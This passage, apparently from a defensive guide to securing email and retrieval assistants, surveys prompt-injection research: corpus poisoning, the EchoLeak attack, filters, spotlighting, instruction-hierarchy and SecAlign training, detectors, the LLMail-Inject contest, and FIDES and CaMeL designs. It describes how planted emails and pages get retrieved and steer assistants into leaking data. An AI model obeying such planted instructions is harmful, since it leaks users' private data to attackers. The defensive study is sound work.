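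An attacker doesn't need the exact question to get a document retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that planted five documents at a time and varied how much of the question each contained. When the documents repeated the whole question, a search with a small modern embedding model ranked at least one in the top ten every time. In another test, the attacker had only some of the words, and the search combined keywords with an older statistical measure of meaning. For long questions, two randomly chosen words were enough in 39.5% of cases, and four were enough in 89.5%.

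Office questions are often short. "What is our parental leave policy?" has only three words that identify its subject, and anyone could guess them. In the collection of short questions, which had about two and a half such words on average, two random words were enough 84.8% of the time.

EchoLeak also had an easier target than Chang and colleagues, who needed one item to be retrieved for one particular question. EchoLeak sent many chunks and needed only one of them to match whatever the employee asked. Ravia gives no success rate, so the email may have failed for many questions. Copilot's index also uses word matching, which may have helped an email whose headings contained the words that employees type.

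The study shows that a command in an unrelated email will rarely reach the model through a search, but this does not mean that an attacker without technical skill will fail.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

Chang and colleagues tested three defences against their optimised strings. The first paraphrased the user's question before searching, so that a string built for one wording might not match another. For most collections, this lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings restored it to its original level.

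The second defence measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The optimised strings read like gibberish and scored higher than genuine documents, but a simple change brought the hostile text's score below theirs while keeping the text effective. The third defence hid random tokens before computing the embedding. It had a negligible effect because a few surviving tokens were often enough for the attack to work.

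None of these defenses would have helped much against EchoLeak. Its headings were normal English, so a perplexity filter would have had nothing to detect, and paraphrasing a question about leave doesn't change its topic.

Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any passage that contained too many of the question's words. The loosest of their six settings rejected a passage only if it contained at least 95% of those words, with rarer words counting for more. With this setting, no document that copied the whole question reached the top ten. The setting also halved the quality of ordinary results in one of their two collections, because a good answer tends to repeat the question's words. A much stricter setting, 40%, stopped most documents that copied only four words but made ordinary results far worse in both collections.

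Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a more careful filter in *SearchInject*. It scores each of the top 100 results for risk, based on how relevant the text is, whether it shows signs of manipulating the search (such as a title stuffed with keywords), and how much it reads like an instruction. The filter withholds results that score above a threshold and continues down the list until ten have passed. The researchers set the threshold to withhold at most 0.5% of legitimate results on a separate set of questions.

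The test of the filter paired each of 300 questions about scientific claims with four kinds of hostile page, for 1,200 cases. With BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rarer words more weight, the filter cut the share of cases in which a hostile page reached the top ten results from 94.08% to 15.83%.

| Kind of hostile page | BM25, before and after | Combined search, before and after |
|---|---|---|
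| Title repeats the question's keywords | 1.000 / 0.083 | 1.000 / 0.083 |
| Opens with a summary written for the question | 1.000 / 0.230 | 0.987 / 0.233 |
| Copies a genuine document and adds instructions | 0.763 / 0.197 | 0.680 / 0.163 |
| Hides keywords in indexed fields | 1.000 / 0.123 | 0.997 / 0.123 |
| All four | 0.9408 / 0.1583 | 0.9158 / 0.1508 |

This is a large reduction, and the ranking of legitimate documents barely changed. The filter withheld 0.59 to 0.65% of them, slightly more than intended.

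The filter would probably do worse on email. All four kinds of page had appeared in its training, and no attacker adapted to it. The researchers also trained it to distinguish instructions from scientific claims. Legitimate email often asks the reader to do something, which scientific abstracts rarely do, so a filter for mail would have to withhold more legitimate messages or let more hostile ones through. The filter was already weaker against polite wording. With the combined search, hostile text phrased as a question about sentiment still got through half the time, and conversational requests got through 47.6% of the time. The kind of page that survived most often opens with a summary of the subject and then gives instructions, and it is also the kind most like an EchoLeak chunk.

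Zhou and colleagues could not show that the filter prevented any successful attack. In a follow-up with two small models, the filter removed the hostile page from 83 of 104 contexts, but neither model had clearly followed the page's instructions even without the filter. They also warn that a low average error can hide a high one for a particular source, which in a mailbox might be a supplier whose messages always read like instructions.

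### Hybrid search and re-ranking

Many products combine embeddings with keyword search to get better results, and this hybrid search can also stop some attacks. Thornton tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security. Each attack used a pair of documents, and both had to rank in the top five results. When the attacker optimised the documents only for embeddings, 38% of the pairs reached the top five in a pure embedding search and none did in a hybrid search.

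Thornton then let the attacker adapt. Adding keywords alone failed in all 25 variations he tried. When he optimised the documents for both kinds of search at once, all 25 pairs reached the top results, although he ran this test on a smaller sample of 2,000 documents. He reports a success rate of 20 to 44% for these attacks because he also required the documents to stay out of the results for ordinary questions. An attacker who sprays a mailbox has no such requirement, so the relevant figure here is 100%.

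A re-ranker scores each shortlisted passage together with the question, so it can assess more precisely whether the passage answers it. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) says that re-rankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly, and so may drop text that scored well on similarity alone. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), adding a re-ranker lowered the share of planted passages that reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and combining it with hybrid search lowered it to 67.3%. The re-ranker added 100 to 200 milliseconds to each search. Both measures are worth having, since they also tend to improve ordinary results, but about two thirds of the planted passages still reached the top ten with both in place. An attacker who writes by hand could also get past the re-ranker by opening with a plausible answer about parental leave and putting the instructions after it.

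Some systems compare the passages with one another instead. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes GRADA, a re-ranker that uses the similarities among retrieved documents to suppress planted ones, and RobustRAG, which limits the effect of a small number of malicious documents by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. These methods suit questions that many legitimate documents answer. They are less useful when an employee asks what the broker quoted, because the answer may be in a single email.

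### Limits per sender

A builder could also limit each outside sender to one chunk in the context. This would stop one long email from taking all K places and pushing out the genuine answer. In Sung and colleagues' combined search, genuine evidence stayed in the top ten for 64.7% of the scientific questions when one planted document copied the question, and for 54.7% when five did.

None of the studies described here tested a limit per sender. The closest method tested was maximal marginal relevance, which avoids choosing passages too similar to those already chosen. Sung and colleagues found that it improved the ranking somewhat but left exposure unchanged, at 100% in one collection and 91% in the other. A limit per sender would probably have the same weakness, because an attacker needs only one retrieved passage. EchoLeak used many sections to match different questions, and one section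 was enough for each question.

Attackers can also write from several addresses. A single limit on all outside email would prevent them from gaining places that way, but the customer would then compete with the attacker for the remaining places. In the earlier example, a limit of one outside chunk admits the customer's email, which scored 0.78, but an attacker's email that scored 0.79 would replace it.

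### Separate searches by origin

Penalties, filters and re-rankers all score each text, and an attacker can try to improve that score by changing the text. But a search restricted to internal material excludes any chunk labelled as outside email, however relevant its wording, just as the permission check excludes a colleague's salary review.

Excluding outside email before ranking can leave more internal chunks for the model. In the example, if the system picks the top four chunks and then deletes the outside ones, it passes only two internal chunks to the model. If it excludes outside email first, it passes four internal chunks. *TriShieldRAG* recommends filtering by provenance during retrieval, although the system it describes applies its trust score after retrieval.

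This protection depends on accurate provenance labels and applies only when the assistant searches internal material alone. When the employee wants outside email, the attacker is in some ways better off than before, because their message no longer has to outrank internal documents. In the example, a search of only outside email would return the attacker's message even if its score fell to 0.30, because the customer's message is the only other one on the subject.

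Builders can reduce that problem by searching outside email more narrowly than internal email. If an employee asks what the insurance broker quoted, the system can search only messages from the broker's domain that passed DMARC. An attacker would then need access to the broker's email account, or a message that the system had mislabeled. This won't work for a question such as "Has anyone complained about late deliveries?", because the employee wants to hear from people she can't name. For those questions, the model will sometimes read a stranger's instructions.

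There is little published evidence for separate searches. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested scores that depend on the source, not separate searches, and Zhou and colleagues write that using provenance in a filter like theirs "remains untested". The case for separate searches rests mainly on how they work. An attacker can't defeat the restriction by rewording an email, and a builder can count the two likely faults, which are outside chunks with the wrong label and outside searches run for questions that didn't need them.

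## Separating retrieved text from instructions: markers, training and detectors

When an employee asks what the insurance broker quoted, the assistant has to read outside email, and a hostile message may reach the model along with the broker's. Builders can still make the assistant less likely to obey it. They can mark retrieved text so that the model treats it as data, choose a model trained by its developer to ignore instructions in such text, or run a separate detector that withholds suspicious messages. All three have scored very well in some tests and badly in others, mostly because attackers tried harder in some tests than in others.

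### Marking the untrusted text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed the best-known markers while working at Microsoft. With spotlighting, software alters the untrusted text before it enters the context, and the system instructions describe the alteration and tell the model never to obey anything in the altered text. There are three versions:

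- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a marker throughout the text, for instance in place of every space, so that "Leave requests go to HR" becomes "Leave^requests^go^to^HR".
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each of which contained an instruction to forget previous instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, it followed the instruction in roughly 50 to 60% of cases. A plain warning in the system instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and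 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, though GPT-4 could still handle most tasks.

These are old models and an easy attack. The scoring also counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so it would miss an email assistant that answered the employee's question correctly and leaked her data in the same response.

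An attacker who learns which delimiters a system uses can type them into an email, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new marker at random for each request. A marker of k characters drawn from a set of N has Nᵏ possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. This makes the marker hard to guess, but an email that simply asks the assistant for a file doesn't need to imitate the marker.

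It also isn't clear why spotlighting works, as Hines and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that it moves the marked text into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google tried a version on email that inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, and would probably be weak against attacks in some languages. If Google's explanation is right, spotlighting works partly by disrupting familiar attack wording, and may do less against an email like EchoLeak's, which contained little of it.

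Spotlighting is still easy to add because it requires no retraining. The safest approach is to mark every retrieved passage, including internal ones. If the software marks only outside email, it will miss the supplier's sentence once a manager has forwarded it or a colleague has pasted it into SharePoint.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Markers rely on the model to follow an instruction about them. Developers can instead train the model to distinguish retrieved text from instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version, which gives the developer's system message the most authority, the user less, and the output of tools such as web search the least.

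A model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user writes "use Spanish", the assistant should comply. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned, and they call an instruction misaligned if it opposes the higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned ones, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranked text were absent.

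For indirect injection, the training relied on the simplifying assumption that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool is misaligned. A second model learned to plant instructions in search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer as if they weren't there. It then resisted attacks much better, including kinds of attack not used in its training, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

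The assumption suits web search better than email, where the employee may want the assistant to do what the finance director's message asks. A more recent statement of the hierarchy, from OpenAI's Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, avoids it. Their rule starts with every possible response and works down through system, developer, user and tool:

- If some of the remaining responses satisfy this source's instructions, keep only those.
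- If none do, ignore this source's conflicting instructions and keep the responses you had.

This settles conflicts between instructions. But suppose the employee asks for a summary of her mail, and one message asks the reader to send the consultant a file. The assistant can do both without conflict, so the rule, read literally, would allow it to send the file. Wallace and colleagues would call the email's request misaligned because it has nothing to do with the summary. A builder can remove the ambiguity by writing into the system instructions that retrieved text may never start an action, so that the email's request conflicts with them.

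Such training depends on the surrounding software to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. If a builder pastes retrieved email into the user's message, the training makes the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that email. The paper cites attacks that forged these labels inside tool output and retrieved documents, so the software must also remove imitation labels from emails.

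### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a related approach with just two ranks, prompt and data, and compares it to the parameterised query. The application passes the prompt and the data separately to a front end, which joins them with reserved separators and filters out any text in the data that could pass for one. The researchers trained a model on ordinary examples and on examples where it had to ignore an extra instruction in the data.

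Attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time against the resulting models. Automated attacks were more successful. On a Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate of an attack that used a language model to refine its wording from 97% to 9%, but an attack that used the target's internal calculations to choose its text still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. Unlike a parameterised query, the separators don't stop the model from acting on the data, and Chen and colleagues call StruQ "not yet fully secure".

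*SecAlign* (2024) changed how the model learns. Each training example contains a real instruction, some data with another instruction planted in it, and two responses. The good response carries out the real instruction and the bad one carries out the planted one. Training then lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets how strongly the difference between them counts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training p equals p₀, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ trained the model only on good responses, while SecAlign also penalises the response the attacker wants.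 With Llama 3 8B, SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%, apparently without making the model less useful.

A problem appeared when researchers tried the method on a larger model with tools. SecAlign had always placed the extra instruction at the end of the data, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an assistant, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply.

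Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data fixed most of this. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for assistants with tools. Both trained versions learned from responses that the original model had written.

| Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Trained, planted instruction always last | 15.5% | 0% |
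| Trained, position varied | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The assistant in the middle row has a perfect security score, but nobody would use it. Product comparisons therefore need both columns.

### A perfect score, and then human attackers

More recently, Guo and colleagues applied hierarchy training to GPT-5 Mini. During training, an attacking model proposed a low-ranked message, tried it on GPT-5 Mini, and revised it based on the result. A short program then graded the final response, for example by checking whether it contained a PIN that GPT-5 Mini was instructed in the system message to keep secret. Some tasks penalised refusal, so that GPT-5 Mini couldn't score well by refusing everything that mentioned a password.

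In an internal OpenAI test, planted instructions tried to make an assistant send malicious emails or take other harmful actions. The original model resisted 44% of them and the trained model resisted all of them, though users' preference for its ordinary answers fell slightly.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, offering bounties for success and letting them refine each attempt. The tasks involved conflicting instructions, as in the PIN example, but not email.

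| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on each response | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, since attackers tried harder and succeeded less. But a model that had resisted every attack on a fixed list still failed on more than one task in nine when people could adapt their attacks. A vendor's figure for prompt injection means little unless the vendor names the test, says whether the attackers could adapt, and gives the number of attempts they had.

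### Detectors and the request to a human reader

A detector is a separate program that flags a message as a likely injection. The simplest kind is a text classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Microsoft's XPIA classifiers in Copilot are meant to catch injections, but the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails got past them. Prompt Shields, a Microsoft classifier trained on the company's private data, has the same purpose.

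If such a classifier receives only the text, it can't tell an attack from a harmless instruction that uses the same words. "Please transfer fifty dollars to this account" is harmless if the user types it to her own assistant and an attack if a stranger plants it in an email the assistant will read. Hines and colleagues add a third case, the accidental injection, in which someone writes such an instruction for a human reader and a model mistakenly carries it out.

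The detector TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside material, and flags changes that suggest the model has drifted from the user's task. Builders can also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a message contains an injection. This is slower and costs more because each check requires another model call.

### LLMail-Inject: 461,640 attempts on an email assistant

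Microsoft tested all of these in a public contest, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*. Participants emailed a simulated employee whose assistant could send mail. They won a level if the assistant retrieved their email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. They couldn't read the assistant's output, but the website showed which of these steps had worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

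The contest had four levels:

1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
2. The user asks for a summary of the ten latest, with the attacker's in the middle.
3. The user asks about a named project, and the assistant searches the mailbox for the ten most relevant emails.
4. The user asks about a budget, the assistant searches in the same way, and the attacker must also get a profit forecast from another email into the outgoing message.

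The fourth level is the closest to EchoLeak. The first phase combined these levels with two models, GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, and with several defences: spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, an LLM judge, or all of them together. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. A second phase in spring 2025 used stronger defences but only the first two levels, and drew another 90,916 submissions.

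In the first phase, about 362,000 submissions reached the model's context. The defences missed 180,000 of them, but only 7,200 of the missed submissions made the assistant call the function that sends email. About 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions, got every detail right. Some participants were only probing the defences, so the rate for serious attacks would be somewhat higher.

Of the 183,000 submissions that a detector flagged, 34,000 (19%) triggered the email function, compared with 4% of those that got past. The wording that made an attack effective also tended to make it easier to detect. Attackers therefore had to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection, so a detector helps even when it misses many attacks.

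The search step at levels 3 and 4 was a weak barrier. With GPT-4o mini, level 1 was the hardest to attack, even though it had no search step and the model always received the hostile email. But participants knew what the user would ask about, so the contest is a poor guide to the exposure rate when an attacker has to guess the topic.

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, but the share of teams that eventually succeeded is less reassuring. This table shows that share for level 4 with GPT-4o mini, and the average number of attempts that successful teams made at that level before their first success.

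| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 535 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not given |

The number of attempts varied widely, with a few teams needing thousands, but on average the judge took about ten times as many attempts to beat as the classifier. Combining the defences worked better than using any one alone. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination with GPT-4o mini. By then the organisers had made many changes, including a list that blocked rewordings of earlier attacks, so they can't say which change was responsible.

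After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on every submission that had triggered the email function. They also ran them on 1,000 real messages from Enron to see how often the detectors flagged harmless mail.

| Detector | Caught, first-phase attacks | Caught, second-phase attacks | False alarms on Enron email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (two versions) | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% | 0.0% |
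| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Combined | 99.8% | not given | 10.0% |

The false-alarm column uses the contest's settings, but the researchers used stricter settings for Prompt Shields and TaskTracker when they measured detection, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same detectors. It is still clear that Microsoft's classifier raised no false alarms but missed at least a third of the attacks, and that it did worse in the second phase, when attackers had more practice. Some of the attacks were hard to classify. One successful email was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who said the boss was shouting at him, asked the reader to send a confirmation he thought they had forgotten, and promised pizza and beer.

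Microsoft may well have improved its classifiers since then, though not enough to stop ReLeak.

### The same emails against newer models

The contest's two models are now old, so Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest attacks on newer models without changing the attack strategy. GPT-4o made the forbidden call in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting in about 23%. The software labelled the emails as tool output for the two GPT-5 models, so the instruction hierarchy should have applied.

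Meta-SecAlign's 70B model failed in 32% of cases, though it had let through only 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo. GPT-5 had let through at most 0.2% on comparable tests. AgentDojo builds its attacks from a few templates, whereas hundreds of people wrote the attacks in this test, and many of the messages read like office mail. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models mainly learn to recognise familiar attacks.

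More recent models did better in a smaller test. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini (18%) and 10 against GPT-5.2 (2%). Nobody refined the attacks after a failure, so both figures are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. Still, models have become considerably harder to steer with a single untailored email. The fall from 58% to 2% across these tests is too large to dismiss, even though the attacks differed.

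However, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### A good detector and a million emails

Even against attackers who don't adapt, a detector with excellent scores can be impractical because almost all email is harmless. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages.

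| | Attacks | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | about 10 | about 5,000 |
| Not flagged | about 0 | about 994,990 |

Only about one flagged message in 500 is a real attack, so an analyst reviewing them will read hundreds of ordinary messages before the first hostile one, and may well have stopped reading carefully by then.

The rates in this example are more favorable than most of those measured on Enron's mail. The company would get 50,000 false alarms at the LLM judge's 5% rate and 100,000 at the combined detectors' 10%. Prompt Shields flagged none of the 1,000 harmless messages, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms.

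How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the system deletes it or sends it to an analyst, 5,000 false alarms are a serious nuisance. If the system only keeps it out of the assistant's context and tells the employee so, the assistant occasionally can't answer a question about a harmless email, which she can still open and read herself. Withholding therefore seems the better default for an email assistant. The builder can also run the detector only on messages the search has retrieved, so a slow and expensive judge has far fewer to check.

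### A hundred attempts

The example also assumes that each attack gets one try. Suppose instead that an attacker writes 100 variants of an email, and that each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the defences. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A defence that stops 99% of attempts would then lose to this attacker 63% of the time.

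Real attempts are not independent. If the variants differ only in a few words, a detector that catches one will probably catch the rest, and if they all pass or fail together, the attacker's chance is still only 1%. If each variant exploits a weakness that the others don't, the same 1% average could add up to certainty. Attackers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while a defender who notices the first few can block the sender.

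Guo and colleagues report a 0.4% success rate per attempt. At that rate, 52 independent attempts per task would break about 19% of tasks, but the human attackers broke 11.7%. Some of the gap comes from rounding and from the number of attempts varying between tasks. The rest suggests that successes cluster, with some tasks broken repeatedly and others never. The 63% figure therefore illustrates the risk of repeated attempts, but a company shouldn't use it as a forecast.

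An attacker outside the company would also get less feedback than the contestants did, because the target's assistant doesn't report which step failed. The attacker could make up for this by first testing the emails on their own copy of the product.

### What a leaky defence is worth

People who build these defences usually argue that even a defence that sometimes fails makes an attack take more effort, not that it stops every attack. The LLMail-Inject results support this. Across all levels, successful teams needed about 506 attempts on average against the LLM judge, compared with 89 against the text classifier. But the argument is weaker if attempts take little effort, which is probably the case now that AI agents can make them, as they did for ReLeak.

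Combining defences can make up for the weaknesses of each. Ahmed and colleagues combined a filter on the user's input, a ranking of sources by provenance and a check on the output, and cut the success rate of attacks on three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%. The combination did 27.3 percentage points better than the best single layer, with 4.8% false alarms and a typical delay of 61 milliseconds. But adding layers doesn't always help. When Guo and colleagues put extra safeguards around their trained model, most added little resistance to fixed attacks and noticeably reduced quality, and some made the model less resistant. The second check on each response still helped against people who adapted their attacks.

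In the earlier example, where an attack succeeded on 5% of the employee's questions, cutting the compliance rate from 50% to 5% would lower that to 0.5%. This is a worthwhile reduction, but the rate is still too high for a finance director's mailbox if one success can send out the quarterly forecast. The case for these defenses is therefore strongest when software outside the model also limits what the assistant can do, because an email that gets past the markers, the training and the detector still cannot make the assistant send anything out.

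## Limiting what the assistant can do after reading outside email

None of the defences described so far stops every hostile email, so a builder should assume the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. The harm then depends on which actions the surrounding software lets the model complete. A useful rule of thumb from Microsoft's *Information-flow control* is that a planted instruction can make an assistant do anything the user could ask it to do.

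### Labels that decide which actions go ahead

Information-flow control can track where a text came from, even after it is copied or forwarded. When the assistant tries to act, the same system can check whether what the assistant has read makes the action too risky. The software labels each text as trusted or untrusted (its integrity) and as public or internal (its confidentiality), and stores these labels separately from the text. When the assistant reads several texts together, the context takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them.

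Suppose the employee has used the assistant to draft a complaint about her salary and then asks it about parental leave. Its search brings up a stranger's email, as in EchoLeak.

| Text in the context | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Her question about leave | Trusted | Public |
| Her draft complaint | Trusted | Internal |
| HR's paragraph on leave | Trusted | Internal |
| The stranger's "updated guide" | Untrusted | Public |
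| Everything together | Untrusted | Internal |

Under the company's policy, the assistant may summarise untrusted and internal text for the employee, but may not send a request outside the company while both are in its context. If the stranger's email causes the model to put the employee's salary in the address of an image, the software blocks the request for that image. The software doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack, so wording the email more carefully doesn't help the attacker.

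The same rule also blocks ordinary work. For example, a customer may email to ask for the current price list, and the employee tells the assistant to reply. The customer's message is labeled untrusted and the price list is labeled internal, the same labels as in the attack, so the software refuses to send the reply.

More detailed labels solve part of this problem. Each text can carry the set of people who may read it, and a text based on several sources keeps only the readers they have in common. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written out of curiosity. A reply that draws on both messages has the readers

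{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, he would be in both sets and the reply could go. This check prevents a leak even though nobody is attacking.

The company could add customers to the price list's permitted readers. The employee could also give a more specific instruction, such as "Send the March price list to Dana at Northfield". The decision to send it would then come from her rather than from anything in the customer's email, which many policies allow. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask her for approval.

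### FIDES: hiding outside text from the planner

In a simple system of this kind, one outside email makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that avoids much of this by hiding outside text from the model that plans the work. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check her last three emails and, if someone wants a meeting, to add it to her calendar.

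1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email. Because the messages are untrusted, the software stores them in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
2. The planner passes those variables to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks whether anyone has requested a meeting. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. These go into another variable, which the planner does not read.
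5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable. Before the call runs, a policy engine compares its labels with the policy for that tool.

A hostile email can still introduce a fake meeting or change a meeting's time, but it can't add a step, such as forwarding a file, because the planner doesn't read the email's text and a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction. The planner may also read a variable in full, but that makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do afterwards.

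FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential action can run only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and data can leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. In the experiments, a call to send email had to meet only one of these conditions, so an employee could send an internal document to someone new if she named both the document and the recipient herself.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant carried out 152 planted instructions. With the policies on, neither FIDES nor the simpler designs carried out any. FIDES carried out 21 when the policies were off, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a hostile message and acting on it.

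The zero shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labeled every type of field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. But a company that has to label its own mail will make mistakes.

The policies also make the assistant somewhat less useful. This table shows the share of tasks completed in the absence of an attack with OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

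| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no policies | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary assistant with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The loss was small for office work and large for banking, where many tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the banking tasks as depending on what the assistant reads during the task, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Asking an assistant to deal with the morning's mail is more like the banking tasks, so the loss measured on office tasks probably understates the loss for an employee who does this.

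FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means the assistant won't pass data directly to someone who shouldn't have it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant cancels a supplier's meeting only when the board has rejected the contract, the cancellation reveals the board's decision. Timing and message length can also leak information.

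FIDES also treats the user's messages and the tools as trusted. By default it checks only tool calls, on the assumption that the answer shown to the user is harmless. That setting would have missed EchoLeak, because the image request was in the answer. Costa and colleagues note that a builder can also apply the policies to answers, which seems essential for an email assistant.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

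Google DeepMind and others published a related design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on the idea of splitting work between two models. A privileged model with tools plans the work, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls proposing this split two years earlier. FIDES uses it too.

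The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in the original idea. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A hostile email can't change that plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the reminder to the attacker. This may not matter much for a reminder, but it would if the assistant were sending a contract.

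CaMeL deals with this by turning the request into a program. The privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a few lines in a restricted version of Python that get the last email, have the quarantined model extract an address, and send the reminder. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an email, a policy checks whether it belongs to a known contact before the reminder is sent. If it doesn't, the system can ask the employee.

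Text that the program reads can determine which existing branch runs but can't add a new one. This makes CaMeL stricter than FIDES, whose planner can read a message and then decide what to do, though it loses some of its later options by reading it. CaMeL's planner can't work through a to-do list that it can see only by opening an email.

Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI. He also quotes its developers, who say it does not solve prompt injection, partly because somebody has to write and maintain the policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict designs such as FIDES and CaMeL have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

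### When one assistant instructs another

Many newer products divide the work among several agents, each with its own tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it correctly.

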